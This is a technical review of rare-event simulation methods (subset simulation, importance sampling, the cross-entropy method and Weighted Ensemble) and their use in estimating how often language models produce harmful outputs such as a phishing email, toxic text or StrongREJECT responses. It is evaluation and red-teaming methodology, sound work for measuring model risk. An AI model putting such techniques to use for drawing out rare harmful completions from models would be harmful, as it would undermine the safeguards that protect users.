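Cérou and Guyader treat subset simulation and adaptive multilevel splitting as two names for one method. In practice, the two differ in how the copies change.

Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, describe a version of subset simulation that splits paths in time instead of running Markov chains. It takes slightly less computation, because each copy of a path reuses the part up to the level. But the copy also keeps everything settled before that point, including uncertain quantities fixed at the start, such as the stiffness of the structure. A Markov chain can revise any part of a sample. In the phishing example from the previous section, a chain over whole responses could in principle replace an opening fraud warning with the email, which splitting in time cannot do.

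### Variance with correlated samples

The states of a chain resemble each other, so 1,000 of them carry less information than 1,000 independent samples. Zuev and colleagues give the relative variance of the estimate at level k as

(1 − pₖ)(1 + γₖ) ÷ (Npₖ)

where γₖ measures the correlation within the chains. For chains of ten states, including the seed, it is

γₖ = 2 × Σ (1 − i/10) × ρₖ(i), with i running from 1 to 9

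Here ρₖ(i) is the correlation between passing level k at one state of a chain and passing it i steps later. γₖ would be 0 if successive states were independent, and 9 if the chains never moved, since every correlation would then be 1. With γₖ at 9, the 1,000 samples would give an estimate only as precise as one from 100 independent samples, one per seed.

For p = 10⁻⁶, with six levels of 10% and N = 1,000 independent samples per level, each level contributes 0.009 to the relative variance. The total is 0.054, so the relative error is 23%. Beck and Zuev report that γ is about 3 when the chains are well tuned, which raises each level's contribution to 0.036, the total to 0.216, and the relative error to 46%. The first level uses plain sampling, so its γ is 0, and correcting for this lowers the error to 43%. The run takes 5,500 evaluations if the seeds keep their scores, or 6,000 if every level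 starts with 1,000 new samples. At this probability, Beck and Zuev put the gain over plain sampling at a factor of about 800.

Reaching a relative error of 10% would take about 19 times as many samples, or roughly 100,000 evaluations, compared with 21,000 draws for idealised splitting and 100 million for plain sampling.

Zuev and colleagues measured the effect of correlation in two problems with about 1,000 inputs each. In one, with p = 10⁻³ and 1,000 samples per level, the relative error over 50 runs was 28%, compared with an estimate of 16% that ignored the correlation. The formula gives 28% if γ is about 2.9. In the other, a six-story steel frame in an earthquake, the corresponding figures were 20% and 13%. They recommend choosing the step size so that the chain accepts 30% to 50% of moves, because very small and very large steps increase the correlation. The level probability matters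 less, and anything from 0.1 to 0.3 works about equally well.

The formula assumes that different chains are uncorrelated, but their seeds may descend from the same sample. If no chain ever moves, 1,000 samples shrink to 100 distinct ones after the first level, ten after the second and one after the third. The run is then stuck, but the formula's result does not show it. Adding up the variances also assumes that errors at different levels are uncorrelated. If they were perfectly correlated, the relative error in the example would be about 100% instead of 43%. Beck and Zuev's version of the formula covers both the uncorrelated and the perfectly correlated case, and they say that numerical experiments fit the uncorrelated case well.

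### Bias and skew

Subset simulation also has a small bias, because it sets each level from the same samples that it uses to estimate the probability of passing that level. It always records this probability as 0.1, but the true value varies from run to run, and the later factors depend on its reciprocal, which averages slightly more than 10 over runs. With N = 1,000 independent samples per level, the bias is about half a per cent per level. It shrinks in proportion to 1/N and is larger when the samples are correlated. A tester can avoid the bias by finding the levels in a pilot run and keeping them fixed in a second run with fresh samples.

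Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, objects that derivations of the method usually justify neglecting this bias with loose arguments about large samples, although it could build up from level to level. He knew of no simulation study that had checked whether it does. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, later ran the algorithm 10,000 times on a problem with a reference probability of 1.33 × 10⁻⁶. The estimates averaged 1.52 × 10⁻⁶ with 500 samples per level and 1.38 × 10⁻⁶ with 4,000. The bias was noticeable in small runs but much smaller than the relative error of a single run, which was 276% with 500 samples and 49% with 4,000.

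Breitung's other statistical complaint is about confidence intervals. He ran subset simulation 500 times on a two-dimensional example. The estimates were far from normally distributed, but their logarithms were close to it, so intervals should be built on the logarithmic scale. With a relative error of 46%, the usual normal interval runs from 0.1 to 1.9 times the estimate, and the logarithmic one runs from about 0.4 to 2.4 times.

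### A score that leads away from the main failure region

All these calculations assume that the chains explore the whole region above each level. Breitung constructed simple problems in which they do not. In one, a system has two independent standard Gaussian inputs, a and b, and fails if a exceeds 4 or b exceeds 5. The failure probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and the first condition accounts for about 99% of it.

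The score rises as a safety margin shrinks, and the margin reaches zero at failure. Each input has its own margin, and the system's margin is the smaller of the two. The margin for b falls from 2.3 to 0.3 as b rises from 0 to 2, then declines slowly to zero at b = 5. The margin for a falls only from 0.85 to 0.5 as a rises from 0 to 3.5, then drops to zero at a = 4. Only about one in 200 samples with a system margin below 0.3 has a large a. The algorithm therefore keeps mostly samples with a large b and usually loses the few with a large a, which lead to the main failure region. The chains rarely return to that region, because nearly every short route between the two regions passes through scores below the current level. A run that reaches only the smaller region gives an estimate of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, roughly 110 times too low.

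Kanjilal and Bect ran this problem 10,000 times for each setting, with a level probability of 20%. They also tested their own remedy, directional subset simulation, which divides the space into sectors around the origin and gives each sector its own levels, so that no direction loses all its samples early. The table shows the results for two ways of dividing the plane in half. The "typical factor" is the root-mean-square error of the logarithm of the estimate, converted back to a factor.

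| Method | Samples per level | Average estimate | Relative error | Typical factor | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset simulation | 500 | 3.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 290% | 78 | 4,527 |
| Subset simulation | 4,000 | 3.26 × 10⁻⁵ | 92% | 5 | 29,347 |
| Directional, regions in separate sectors | 500 | 3.61 × 10⁻⁵ | 133% | 3 | 4,816 |
| Directional, regions in separate sectors | 4,000 | 3.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 40% | 1.5 | 37,845 |
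| Directional, badly placed sectors | 500 | 3.51 × 10⁻⁵ | 296% | 76 | 5,093 |
| Directional, badly placed sectors | 4,000 | 3.27 × 10⁻⁵ | 96% | 6 | 39,787 |

With 500 samples per level, the average estimate from ordinary subset simulation is within 2% of the reference value, but most runs are far too low and a few very high ones raise the average. This is the "apparent bias" that Bréhier and colleagues observed in splitting. The variance formula with γ = 3 gives a relative error of just over 40%, about a seventh of the actual error. A tester with a single run would have no reason to doubt that figure, since the chains move freely within the region they have found.

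The directional method helps only if the sectors separate the failure regions. When Kanjilal and Bect put the main region in the same sector as half of the smaller one, the method did no better than the original. They suggest choosing the sectors using expert knowledge of how the system fails. Without that knowledge, the obvious choice is to divide the input space by the sign of each input, which gives four sectors for two inputs and 1,024 for ten.

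### Missed regions, flat scores and jumps

Missing a failure region doesn't always spoil the estimate. The problem that Kanjilal and Bect used to show the bias has four failure regions that mirror one another. Subset simulation often lost some of them, but this did not make the estimates too low. At every level, the chance of passing the next level is the same in all four regions, so samples from any of them can represent the rest. The directional method found all four but gave slightly less accurate estimates of the total, because it had to estimate more levels from the same number of samples. A tester who wants to know every way a system can fail may still prefer the directional method.

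The shape of the score can cause problems even with a single failure region. Where the score is flat, many samples tie. Cérou and Guyader break ties with an extra random number, which keeps the ranking well defined but does not guide the search toward failure. If the score jumps, there may be no level whose probability of being exceeded lies between one in ten and one in a million, and the method has to cross that gap by chance.

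Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022), in *Branching Subset Simulation*, propose a variant for cases where the chains fail to explore the whole space. *Subset sampling method*, from the open-source uncertainty-analysis library OpenTURNS, warns users that such counterexamples exist and that any insight into the system's behavior can help to avoid dramatic errors. Neither makes a single run trustworthy when nobody knows where the failures are.

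### From images to text

Image classifiers are a fairly natural next step from buildings. The rare event might be that small random changes to a picture make the classifier choose the wrong class. Pixel values are practically continuous, so a chain can change them slightly at each step, and the score can be how far the classifier's output for the highest-scoring wrong class is ahead of its output for the right one. Webb and co-authors applied adaptive multilevel splitting to computer-vision models in 2019, with chains that moved through the space of input images. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) cites that work as a precursor of its own method, which moves through a language model's internal activations, where values are also continuous.

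Subset simulation is harder to apply to text because no obvious score rises gradually as a refusal turns into a phishing email. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) call the hand-made score the bottleneck of subset simulation and say that no such score arises naturally for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules.

Text also needs a chain that leaves the model's distribution unchanged. Au and Beck's step can't change tokens one by one as if they were independent, because each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it. The step could instead change the independent random numbers used to pick the tokens, but a small change to an early number can select a different token and change the rest of the response. The alternative is to edit the text directly and accept or reject each edit with the Metropolis–Hastings rule, using the probability of the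 whole response.

Finally, the chain must mix well enough to reach every important kind of harmful response in the number of steps available. If it changes a refusal into a phishing email one word at a time, most of the intermediate texts are garbled mixtures of the two, and the model gives them very low probabilities. The chain will therefore reject almost every move towards them, and a run that starts with 1,000 refusals may end with only slightly altered versions of them.

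## Importance sampling and the cross-entropy method

Importance sampling draws complete, independent samples from a proposal distribution and corrects the estimate with importance weights, so it doesn't need a chain of intermediate texts between a refusal and a phishing email. The hard part is choosing the proposal, and a poor one can give a worse estimate than plain sampling.

### The zero-variance proposal

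In theory there is a perfect proposal. A single sample x from a proposal Q gives the estimate Z = h(x)P(x)/Q(x), where P is the original distribution and h(x) is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise. Its mean is p for every proposal that covers the event, so the proposal with the smallest second moment also has the smallest variance. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

p² = (Σ P(x)h(x))² ≤ Σ Q(x) × Σ P(x)²h(x)/Q(x) = E[Z²]

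because Q sums to 1. The two sides are equal only if P(x)h(x)/Q(x) is the same for every x that Q can produce, which means that

Q*(x) = P(x)h(x)/p

The ideal importance sampling distribution is the original distribution conditioned on the event. Every sample from it falls in the event and has weight p, but its formula contains p, the probability being estimated, as de Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005) point out in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*.

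Sampling from Q* is also hard for a program that writes one token at a time. If c is the committor, the probability under Q* of adding token u to the text so far is

P(u | text) × c(text + u) ÷ c(text)

In the phishing example used for splitting, only one response in 100,000 opens with the email's first line, but these responses account for nine tenths of p. Q* would therefore open with the email 90% of the time and with a fraud warning 10% of the time. To sample from Q*, the program would need the committor at every step.

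In practice, one picks a family of proposals that are easy to sample from and whose probabilities are easy to compute, then looks for a member close to Q*.

### Exponential tilting

The classical family uses a score s(x) and a number θ that sets the strength of the change:

Q(x) = P(x)e^(θs(x)) ÷ M(θ), where M(θ) is the average of e^(θs(x)) under P

Exponential tilting draws each output x with probability proportional to p(x)e^(θs(x)), where p(x) is its probability under the original model and s(x) is its score. When θ is positive, outputs with higher scores become more likely. The weight of an output is M(θ)e^(−θs(x)), where M(θ) is the average of e^(θs(x)) under the original model. If the event is a score of at least γ, every output in the event has weight at most M(θ)e^(−θγ), so the second moment of the one-sample estimate is at most the square of this number. The bound is smallest when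 the average score under the tilted distribution equals γ, so the usual rule is to choose θ to meet this condition.

Suppose a text has 20 positions, and a classifier flags each one independently with probability 0.05. The event is at least 10 flags, and its probability is about 1.13 × 10⁻⁸. Tilting by the number of flags simply changes the flag rate, and the rule sets it to 0.5, which gives an average of 10 flags. A sample with k flags then has the weight

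0.1ᵏ × 1.9²⁰⁻ᵏ

The event now occurs in 59% of samples. A hit with exactly 10 flags has a weight of 6.1 × 10⁻⁸, or 5.4 times p, and hits with more flags have much smaller weights. The relative variance per sample is about 4.2, so a relative error of 10% takes roughly 420 samples, compared with about 9 × 10⁹ for plain sampling.

The advantage grows as the event becomes rarer. With 200 positions and at least 100 flags, p falls to about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁴, but the relative variance rises only to about 15. The estimator is logarithmically efficient, meaning that the ratio log E[Z²] ÷ log p tends to 2 as p shrinks. For a sum of n independent terms with well-behaved tails, this follows because p falls at the same exponential rate as the bound M(θ)e^(−θγ), by Cramér's theorem from large deviations theory, and the second moment falls at least as fast as the square of that bound. *On Monte Carlo estimation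 of large deviations probabilities* (Sadowsky, 1996) unified and generalised earlier proofs of special cases.

A proposal can also make the event too common, so a high hit rate is weak evidence that a proposal is good. At a flag rate of 0.9, almost every sample is a hit, but the relative variance is about 141,000. Under the original distribution, 99.8% of the event's probability comes from texts with exactly 10 or 11 flags, and this proposal produces such texts in only about six of every 100,000 samples. A tester who drew 420 samples would have a 97% chance of seeing none, and the average estimate in those cases would be more than 500 times too low. Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage.

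### When a plausible tilt is worse than plain sampling

Even a tilt that follows the rule can fail if the event can happen in more than one way. *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* (Glasserman and Wang, 1997) gives cases in which the variance falls more slowly than that of plain sampling, grows as the event becomes rarer, or is infinite.

A single standard Gaussian variable is enough to show how. Let the event be a value above 4 or below −5, with a total probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The upper tail accounts for 99% of it, so the natural tilt moves the mean to 4. The weight of a value x is then e^(8 − 4x), which is at least e²⁸ for anything below −5. The lower tail contributes

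e¹⁶ × Pr(a standard Gaussian is below −1) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶

to the second moment, whereas the whole second moment of plain sampling is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. If both thresholds move outwards in proportion, the event becomes rarer and the tilted estimator's variance grows.

Nobody would notice this variance in an experiment, because values below −5 are at least nine standard deviations from the new mean and no realistic run will include one. The estimates will be within about 1% of p. Cases like this led Bai and colleagues to argue that variance can be too strict a criterion. But if the tester knows only about the lower tail and moves the mean to −5, the estimates will again agree closely with one another and be about 110 times too low.

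A mixture fixes the problem if both routes are known. If half the samples come from a Gaussian centred at 4 and half from one centred at −5, the mixture gives every value at least half the density that either component would give it alone. Each tail then contributes at most twice as much to the second moment as it would under its own tilt. The relative variance is about 10, so roughly 1,000 samples give a relative error of 10%, compared with 3.1 million for plain sampling. Glasserman and Wang also repaired their examples by giving explicit weight to the less likely routes, and Chan and Lai (2007) responded to those examples with mixtures of tilted distributions in *Efficient importance sampling for Monte Carlo evaluation of exceedance probabilities*.

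### Learning the proposal with the cross-entropy method

Tilting requires a formula for the effect of θ. For complicated systems there usually isn't one, and the tester has to learn the proposal from samples. Reuven Rubinstein published an adaptive method in 1997 that minimised the variance of the estimate, and in 1999 he replaced the variance with a quantity that is easier to minimise. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or cross-entropy distance, from the ideal proposal Q* to a candidate Q:

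D(Q*‖Q) = Σ Q*(x) ln[Q*(x)/Q(x)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and large if Q gives too little probability to outputs that are common under Q*. Only the part containing ln Q(x) depends on the candidate, so the best candidate maximises Σ P(x)h(x) ln Q(x) ÷ p. The unknown p can be ignored because it scales every candidate's total equally. Maximising the remaining sum is maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a distribution to data, with the hits as the data.

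At the start, however, there are no hits. The method therefore works through a series of easier events, as splitting does, but it refits the proposal at each level instead of copying samples. De Boer and colleagues give these steps:

1. Start with the original distribution as the proposal.
2. Draw N samples from the current proposal and sort them by score. Set the level so that a fixed fraction of them, typically 1% to 10%, reach it. If that level would be above the final one, use the final one.
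3. Refit the proposal to the samples that reached the level, counting each in proportion to its importance weight.
4. If the level is below the final one, return to step 2.
5. Draw fresh samples from the last proposal and compute the importance-sampling estimate.

In the example with 20 positions, step 3 sets the new flag rate to the weighted average share of flagged positions in the retained samples. The table shows how the method proceeds with a fraction of 10%, a single flag rate for all positions, and enough samples per round to make random error negligible.

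| Round | Flag rate of the proposal | Level | Samples at or above the level | Refitted flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 2 flags | 26% | 0.118 |
| 2 | 0.118 | 4 flags | 20% | 0.209 |
| 3 | 0.209 | 7 flags | 11% | 0.355 |
| 4 | 0.355 | 10 flags | 13% | 0.502 |

More than 10% of samples reach each level because many samples tie. The final rate is almost identical to the one from tilting. With 1,000 samples per round, a real run would vary slightly around these values, and the whole estimate would take about 4,400 samples, including 420 for the last step. Idealised splitting would need about 35,000 samples for the same precision. The cross-entropy method needs fewer here because a single number describes nearly everything about how the event happens.

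De Boer and colleagues tested the cross-entropy method on a small network with five links of random length, estimating the probability that the shortest route between two points exceeds a limit. Five rounds of 1,000 samples and a final run of 100,000 gave an estimate of 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 3%. Plain sampling needed 100 million samples to match that error and took about 2,000 times as much computing time. The method raised the average sampled length of one link from 0.25 to 1.69, but that of another only from 0.10 to 0.13.

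The weights in step 3 keep the proposal aimed at Q*. The same tutorial describes a version for optimisation that omits them, in which the proposal often collapses onto one high-scoring output. That works for finding an example of a failure, but the proposal then gives almost no probability to the other ways the failure can happen.

### What the family can represent

De Boer and colleagues cite a proof that, under mild conditions, the cross-entropy method stops after finitely many rounds and its fitted parameters converge to the best ones in the proposal family. The final estimate is also unbiased for any fitted proposal that covers the whole event, because it uses fresh samples. But neither result implies that the best member of the family is a good proposal.

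Suppose the event in the 20-position example is that the first ten positions all carry flags or the last ten all do. Its probability is about 2 × 10⁻¹³. In a text that meets this condition, one half is full of flags and the other has very few, so each position has a flag about 52.5% of the time. If the proposal family treats the positions as independent, the best fit gives every position that rate. Most of its samples have flags scattered over both halves, and only about one in 300 is a hit. The relative variance is close to 200,000, which is still millions of times lower than with plain sampling. A mixture of two proposals, each of which puts a flag on every position in one half and leaves the other half at its original rate, would have almost no variance.

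A proposal family with more parameters needs more samples to fit. De Boer and colleagues advise using more samples per round than there are parameters, and 5 to 10 times as many samples as parameters for one class of problem. For a 20-token response from GPT-2 Small, a table with one probability for each token at each position has about a million parameters, and it still ignores how each token depends on the ones before it. Most tokens would never appear among the retained samples, so maximum likelihood would set their probabilities to zero. The proposal could then never produce those tokens, and the estimate would leave out every harmful response that contains one, without any warning. For the optimisation version of the method, the tutorial recommends averaging each new fit with the previous one, which prevents such zeros.

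### Why long outputs make weights degenerate

The weight of a response is a product of one factor per token, so if the factors are independent, its second moment is the product of their second moments. Suppose that at each step the model gives two tokens equal probability and the proposal changes the probabilities to about 0.55 and 0.45. Each token then multiplies the second moment by about 1.01, and after 500 tokens it is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. If the proposal changes the probabilities to about 0.65 and 0.35, the factor is about 1.1 and the second moment after 500 tokens is about 5 × 10²⁰.

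In the second case, the average weight is still exactly 1, but a typical weight is about 10⁻¹⁰. Nearly all of the average comes from responses that the proposal almost never generates, a problem called weight degeneracy. In a finite sample, one or two weights are usually much larger than the rest and determine the estimate, which is nearly always too low.

A common measure of the damage is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would give the same precision as the weighted ones. It equals the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With a second moment of 145, 10,000 samples have an effective sample size of about 69. This figure is unreliable when it matters most, because testers compute it from the weights they have sampled, which may not include the largest ones. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in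 importance sampling*, describe the same inherent unreliability in estimating the variance from the simulated data.

Importance weights degenerate when the proposal changes the probabilities of tokens unrelated to the event. Suppose the 20 positions sit in a longer text, and the proposal also changes the distributions of 500 unrelated tokens, each of which multiplies the second moment of the weight by 1.01. A relative error of 10% then takes about 75,000 samples instead of 420. With a factor of 1.1, importance sampling is far worse than plain sampling. Length alone does not cause degeneracy. The proposal for 200 positions raised every flag rate tenfold, but its relative variance was only 15 because about half the positions have flags in texts that belong to the event.

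### How many samples are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the number of samples needed is roughly

n ≈ e^D, where D = D(Q*‖Q)

The estimate is probably close to p if n is well above this number, and probably too low if n is well below it. "Well above" means that ln n exceeds D by more than the typical spread of the logarithm of the weights, so the result is most useful when that spread is small compared with D. If Q is the original distribution, D is −ln p and e^D is 1/p, which agrees with what is known about plain sampling. In the flag example, e^D is about 4.7 for a flag rate of 0.5 and about 115,000 for a rate of 0.9.

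Their theorem also bounds the error. If n = e^(D+t), the average absolute error as a fraction of p is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2√Pr(ln[w(x)/p] > D + t/2)

where w(x) is the importance weight of an output x drawn from Q*. Even if the second term is zero, getting the first down to 0.1 takes 10,000 × e^D samples. For the flag example that is about 47,000, although the variance shows that 420 are enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis say that they made no attempt at tight error bounds. The result identifies the scale at which an estimate begins to work, and a tester still needs other means to find its precision.

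The second moment often overstates that scale. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that e^D never exceeds the relative second moment, E[Z²]/p², and that the gap between them can be arbitrarily large. For the even choices above, with the whole distribution as the target, e^D is exactly the square root of the second moment. The 500 tokens therefore require about 12 samples in the mild case and about 2 × 10¹⁰ in the severe one, instead of 145 and 5 × 10²⁰. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) derives minimum sample sizes from both measures without taking a limit.

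Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, refine the threshold into an exact condition. Over a sequence of problems, the ratio of the estimate to p tends to 1 if and only if w(x)/(np) tends to zero for an output x drawn from Q*. This means that a typical example of the event must account for a vanishing share of the total. They also show that having the expected number of hits grow without limit is enough for plain sampling but not for importance sampling.

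Their Gaussian example shows a weakness in the cross-entropy criterion. If the event is that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds 4, the closest Gaussian to Q* has a mean of about 4.23 and a standard deviation of about 0.22. This proposal is almost perfect by the Chatterjee–Diaconis measure, since e^D is about 1.5. But the importance-sampling estimate has infinite variance, because the narrow proposal gives too little probability to values well above 4, where the weights grow without bound. A Gaussian with mean 4 and the original standard deviation of 1 gives a relative variance of about 4.5. Beh and colleagues conjecture that, once there are enough samples for both methods to work, plain sampling may converge faster than importance sampling with their closest Gaussian.

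### Two remedies for high dimensions

Rubinstein and Glynn (2009), in *How to Deal with the Curse of Dimensionality of Likelihood Ratios*, report that the standard advice at the time was not to use importance sampling in high-dimensional problems. Their screening method identifies the few "bottleneck" parameters that matter most for the event and changes only those. Every other input keeps its original distribution, so its factor in the weight is exactly 1. In the five-link network, screening would probably keep the original distribution for the link whose average length hardly changed.

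For the phishing request, a comparable proposal would start half of all responses with the email's first line and let the unmodified model write everything else. A response with that opening would have a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁵, regardless of its length. From a hundred samples, the tester could estimate the contribution of direct openings, which is nine tenths of p, with a relative error of about 11%. The remaining tenth, which comes from fraud warnings, would be as hard to measure as before. The tester would also need to know the opening in advance.

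Chan and Kroese, in *Improved Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, trace the failure of the standard method to step 3, where the importance weights used for refitting also degenerate. The fitted proposal can then be far from the best in its family, even if the best one is good. They instead draw samples from Q* with a Markov chain, which does not require knowing p, and fit the proposal to these samples in one step without weights. They then compute the estimate from independent samples of the fitted proposal.

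They tested this on a problem much like the flag example, in which each position has a 0.1 probability of being flagged and the event is that at least 60% of positions are flagged. With 50 positions, p is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸. The standard method used 40,000 samples to fit its proposal and the new one used 10,000, but the standard method's final estimate still had about 20% more variance. With 80 positions, its variance was more than 100 times that of the new method.

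In a model of loan defaults with 1,000 borrowers, Chan and Kroese's method estimated a probability of 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ with a relative error of 0.9% from 50,000 final samples. The proposal had only five adjustable parameters, four of which described two random factors that affect all the borrowers. Chan and Kroese also used the samples from Q* to minimise the variance directly. If the family of proposals includes the original distribution, the best proposal by this criterion can't have a higher variance than plain sampling, but the cross-entropy criterion doesn't guarantee this. The direct version was slower to fit and only slightly more accurate in these tests.

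Both remedies are hard to apply to text. Screening needs a short list of choices that decide whether the event happens, but a harmful response may have many possible openings and wordings. The one-step fit needs a Markov chain over responses, which raises the same difficulties as in subset simulation. Yang and colleagues add that a proposal for a language model has to coordinate changes to many next-token distributions, each of which depends on the text so far. They also find that reinforcing outputs already observed can fail.

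Exponential tilting has the same problem. The tilted probability of a language model's next token depends on the average of e^(θs(x)) over all possible continuations, which is as hard to compute as the committor. When positions are independent, a tilt on the number of flags avoids this calculation because it changes each position separately.

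## Splitting responses while the model writes them

Splitting in time suits language models because a tester can copy, for example, the first 40 tokens of a response and let the original model continue each copy with fresh random numbers. Each continuation is then an exact draw from the model's distribution given those tokens, so the tester doesn't have to wait for a Markov chain to mix or reject any edits. Every intermediate text is also the model's own output, and the copies can share the computation already done on their common beginning. The difficulty is choosing which beginnings to copy.

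### Weighted Ensemble

Liu and colleagues adapt a method called Weighted Ensemble, which Huber and Kim introduced in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other. Adaptive splitting first runs every particle to the end and then discards the lowest. Weighted Ensemble instead pauses all the particles at fixed checkpoints, such as every four tokens. Each of the N particles carries a weight, initially 1/N, and each round has three steps:

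1. Extend. The original model adds the next few tokens to every particle. The weights stay the same.
2. Bin. The algorithm sorts the particles into groups (bins) of texts that should have similar chances of ending in the event.
3. Resample. The algorithm divides the N places equally among the occupied bins. For each place, it picks a parent from that bin with probability proportional to the parent's weight, and copies its text. All copies in a bin get the same weight, and together they keep the bin's total.

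After the last tokens there is no resampling. The estimate is the total weight of the responses that the judge counts as the event.

Suppose 1,000 particles answer the phishing request, and after four tokens 990 of them have begun a refusal. The other ten form their own bin, with a total weight of 0.01. Each bin now gets 500 particles, so each refusal has weight 0.99/500 = 0.00198 and each copy of the other ten has weight 0.01/500 = 0.00002. If five of those 500 copies eventually contain the email, they add 10⁻⁴ to the estimate. Without the copying, the ten originals would most likely have produced no email.

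As in adaptive splitting, the weights compensate exactly for the copying, so the estimate is unbiased for any number of particles and any bins. The bins and the number of places each one gets may depend on anything that has happened so far in the run and may change from one checkpoint to the next.

Bins also don't have to be ordered, whereas multilevel splitting needs a score that ranks every text. A cluster of texts that the model represents similarly can serve as a bin even if nobody knows whether it is closer to the event than another cluster.

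### Two sources of variance

Liu and colleagues prove that, for large N, the estimate is approximately normal with variance σ²/N, where

σ² = Σ (π²/α) × (U + V)

The sum is over the bins at the starting point and at each resampling checkpoint. For each bin, π is the probability that the original model's text falls in it, and α is the share of particles it receives. U is the variance that the next few tokens add to the committor (the chance, given the text so far, that the event will occur), averaged over the bin. V is the variance of the committor among the texts already in the bin. The starting point has a single bin, with π = α = 1 and V = 0.

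U comes from the model's randomness, and V comes from picking parents at random. If a bin mixes a few promising texts with many hopeless ones, resampling can easily drop the promising ones. Good bins make V small and let the algorithm give more particles to texts whose outcomes are uncertain. Plain sampling has p(1 − p) in place of σ², so the gain over it is p(1 − p)/σ².

More bins don't always help, because they all share the same N particles. When each bin gets an equal share, doubling the number of bins at a checkpoint reduces the variance from that checkpoint only if the sum of π²(U + V) falls by more than half. Suppose the algorithm splits one bin into two, containing 99% and 1% of the probability, and texts in both have the same prospects. The variance then almost doubles, because only half the particles now represent 99% of the probability. The best allocation gives each bin particles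 in proportion to π√(U + V), but computing it requires the committor.

The formula assumes that the bins stay fixed as N grows. In the experiments, some bins come from clustering the run's own particles, so Liu and colleagues treat the formula as an approximation. Unbiasedness doesn't depend on this assumption.

### Internal representations first, the judge's score later

After four tokens, there is usually little text for the judge to score, so Liu and colleagues first form bins using the model's hidden representations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. Earlier research had found that these can carry signals about the safety of the eventual response. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, groups texts with similar representations. From a preset token onwards, the researchers bin the partial texts by the judge's score instead, with boundaries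 at the median, the 75th percentile, the 87.5th percentile and so on, plus some fixed boundaries to separate the highest scores.

The main test used TinyStories-33M, a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. The prompt describes a girl who finds a strange cabinet, and the event occurs when a classifier gives the 20-token continuation a toxicity score at or above a set threshold. The reference probability, estimated from 1,048,576 plain samples, is 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each Weighted Ensemble run used 14,336 particles, with a checkpoint every four tokens, and Liu and colleagues report results over 40 random seeds. They gave the same total number of samples to two methods that train a proposal, twisted sequential Monte Carlo (described below) and the importance sampler of Angell and colleagues, which steers the model's activations. Each used 10,240 samples for training and 4,096 for the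 estimate.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation of one run | Runs returning zero | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (calculated) | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 84% | 1 |
| Weighted Ensemble, final-layer average, then score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Weighted Ensemble, score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random bins | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 91.2% | 0.18 |
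| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.5% | 0.5 (calculated) |
| Activation steering | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.9% | 0.6 (calculated) |

Liu and colleagues do not report gains for the last two methods, so the table gives values calculated with their formula from the reported standard deviations, counting the training samples. The gains rise to about 1.6 and 2.2 if the training samples are not counted, for instance because many later runs reuse the same proposal.

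The best Weighted Ensemble setup shown averages the final layer's representations over all the tokens written so far, then switches to the judge's score at token 8. One run is as precise as about 31,000 plain samples, but its standard deviation is still about 160% of the target probability. Reducing this relative error to 10% would take about 260 runs, or 3.7 million samples, compared with 8.1 million for plain sampling. This improvement is modest, and it doesn't count the extra computation for clustering and for scoring partial texts.

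The average over seeds is within 4% of the reference, but some of that closeness must be luck, because the average has a standard error of about 25% and the reference, which comes from only 13 hits, has a relative error of 28%. (The reported shares of zero runs are multiples of 1/34, so the Weighted Ensemble figures may come from 34 runs rather than 40, which makes little difference here.) Even the score-only average, 50% above the reference, is compatible with it. The gains are a better guide to which setup works, although the gain for random bins depends on about three nonzero runs.

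With the score alone, 97.3% of the final particles were hits, and their effective sample size was 751. That many independent samples would give a relative error of around 4%, but the actual relative error was almost 390%. Most of the hits presumably descended from a few early texts that happened to survive, and the effective sample size doesn't account for shared ancestors.

Weighted Ensemble can run without access to a model's internals, but reading the hidden representations requires that access. For a closed model, a tester would have to use the judge's score throughout or cluster the texts with a separate embedding model. The first option did worse than plain sampling in this test, and Liu and colleagues leave the second to future work.

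### Results on Llama-3.1-8B

Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests from StrongREJECT on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run and five runs per request. These events were much more common, with reference probabilities of 2.6% for a disinformation request, 3.8% for one about hate or harassment, and 0.25% for one about illegal goods. The averages from Weighted Ensemble with hidden representations were off by 14%, 16%, and 26%, respectively. Errors ranged from 31% to 129% for activation steering and from 54% to 100% for twisted sequential Monte Carlo.

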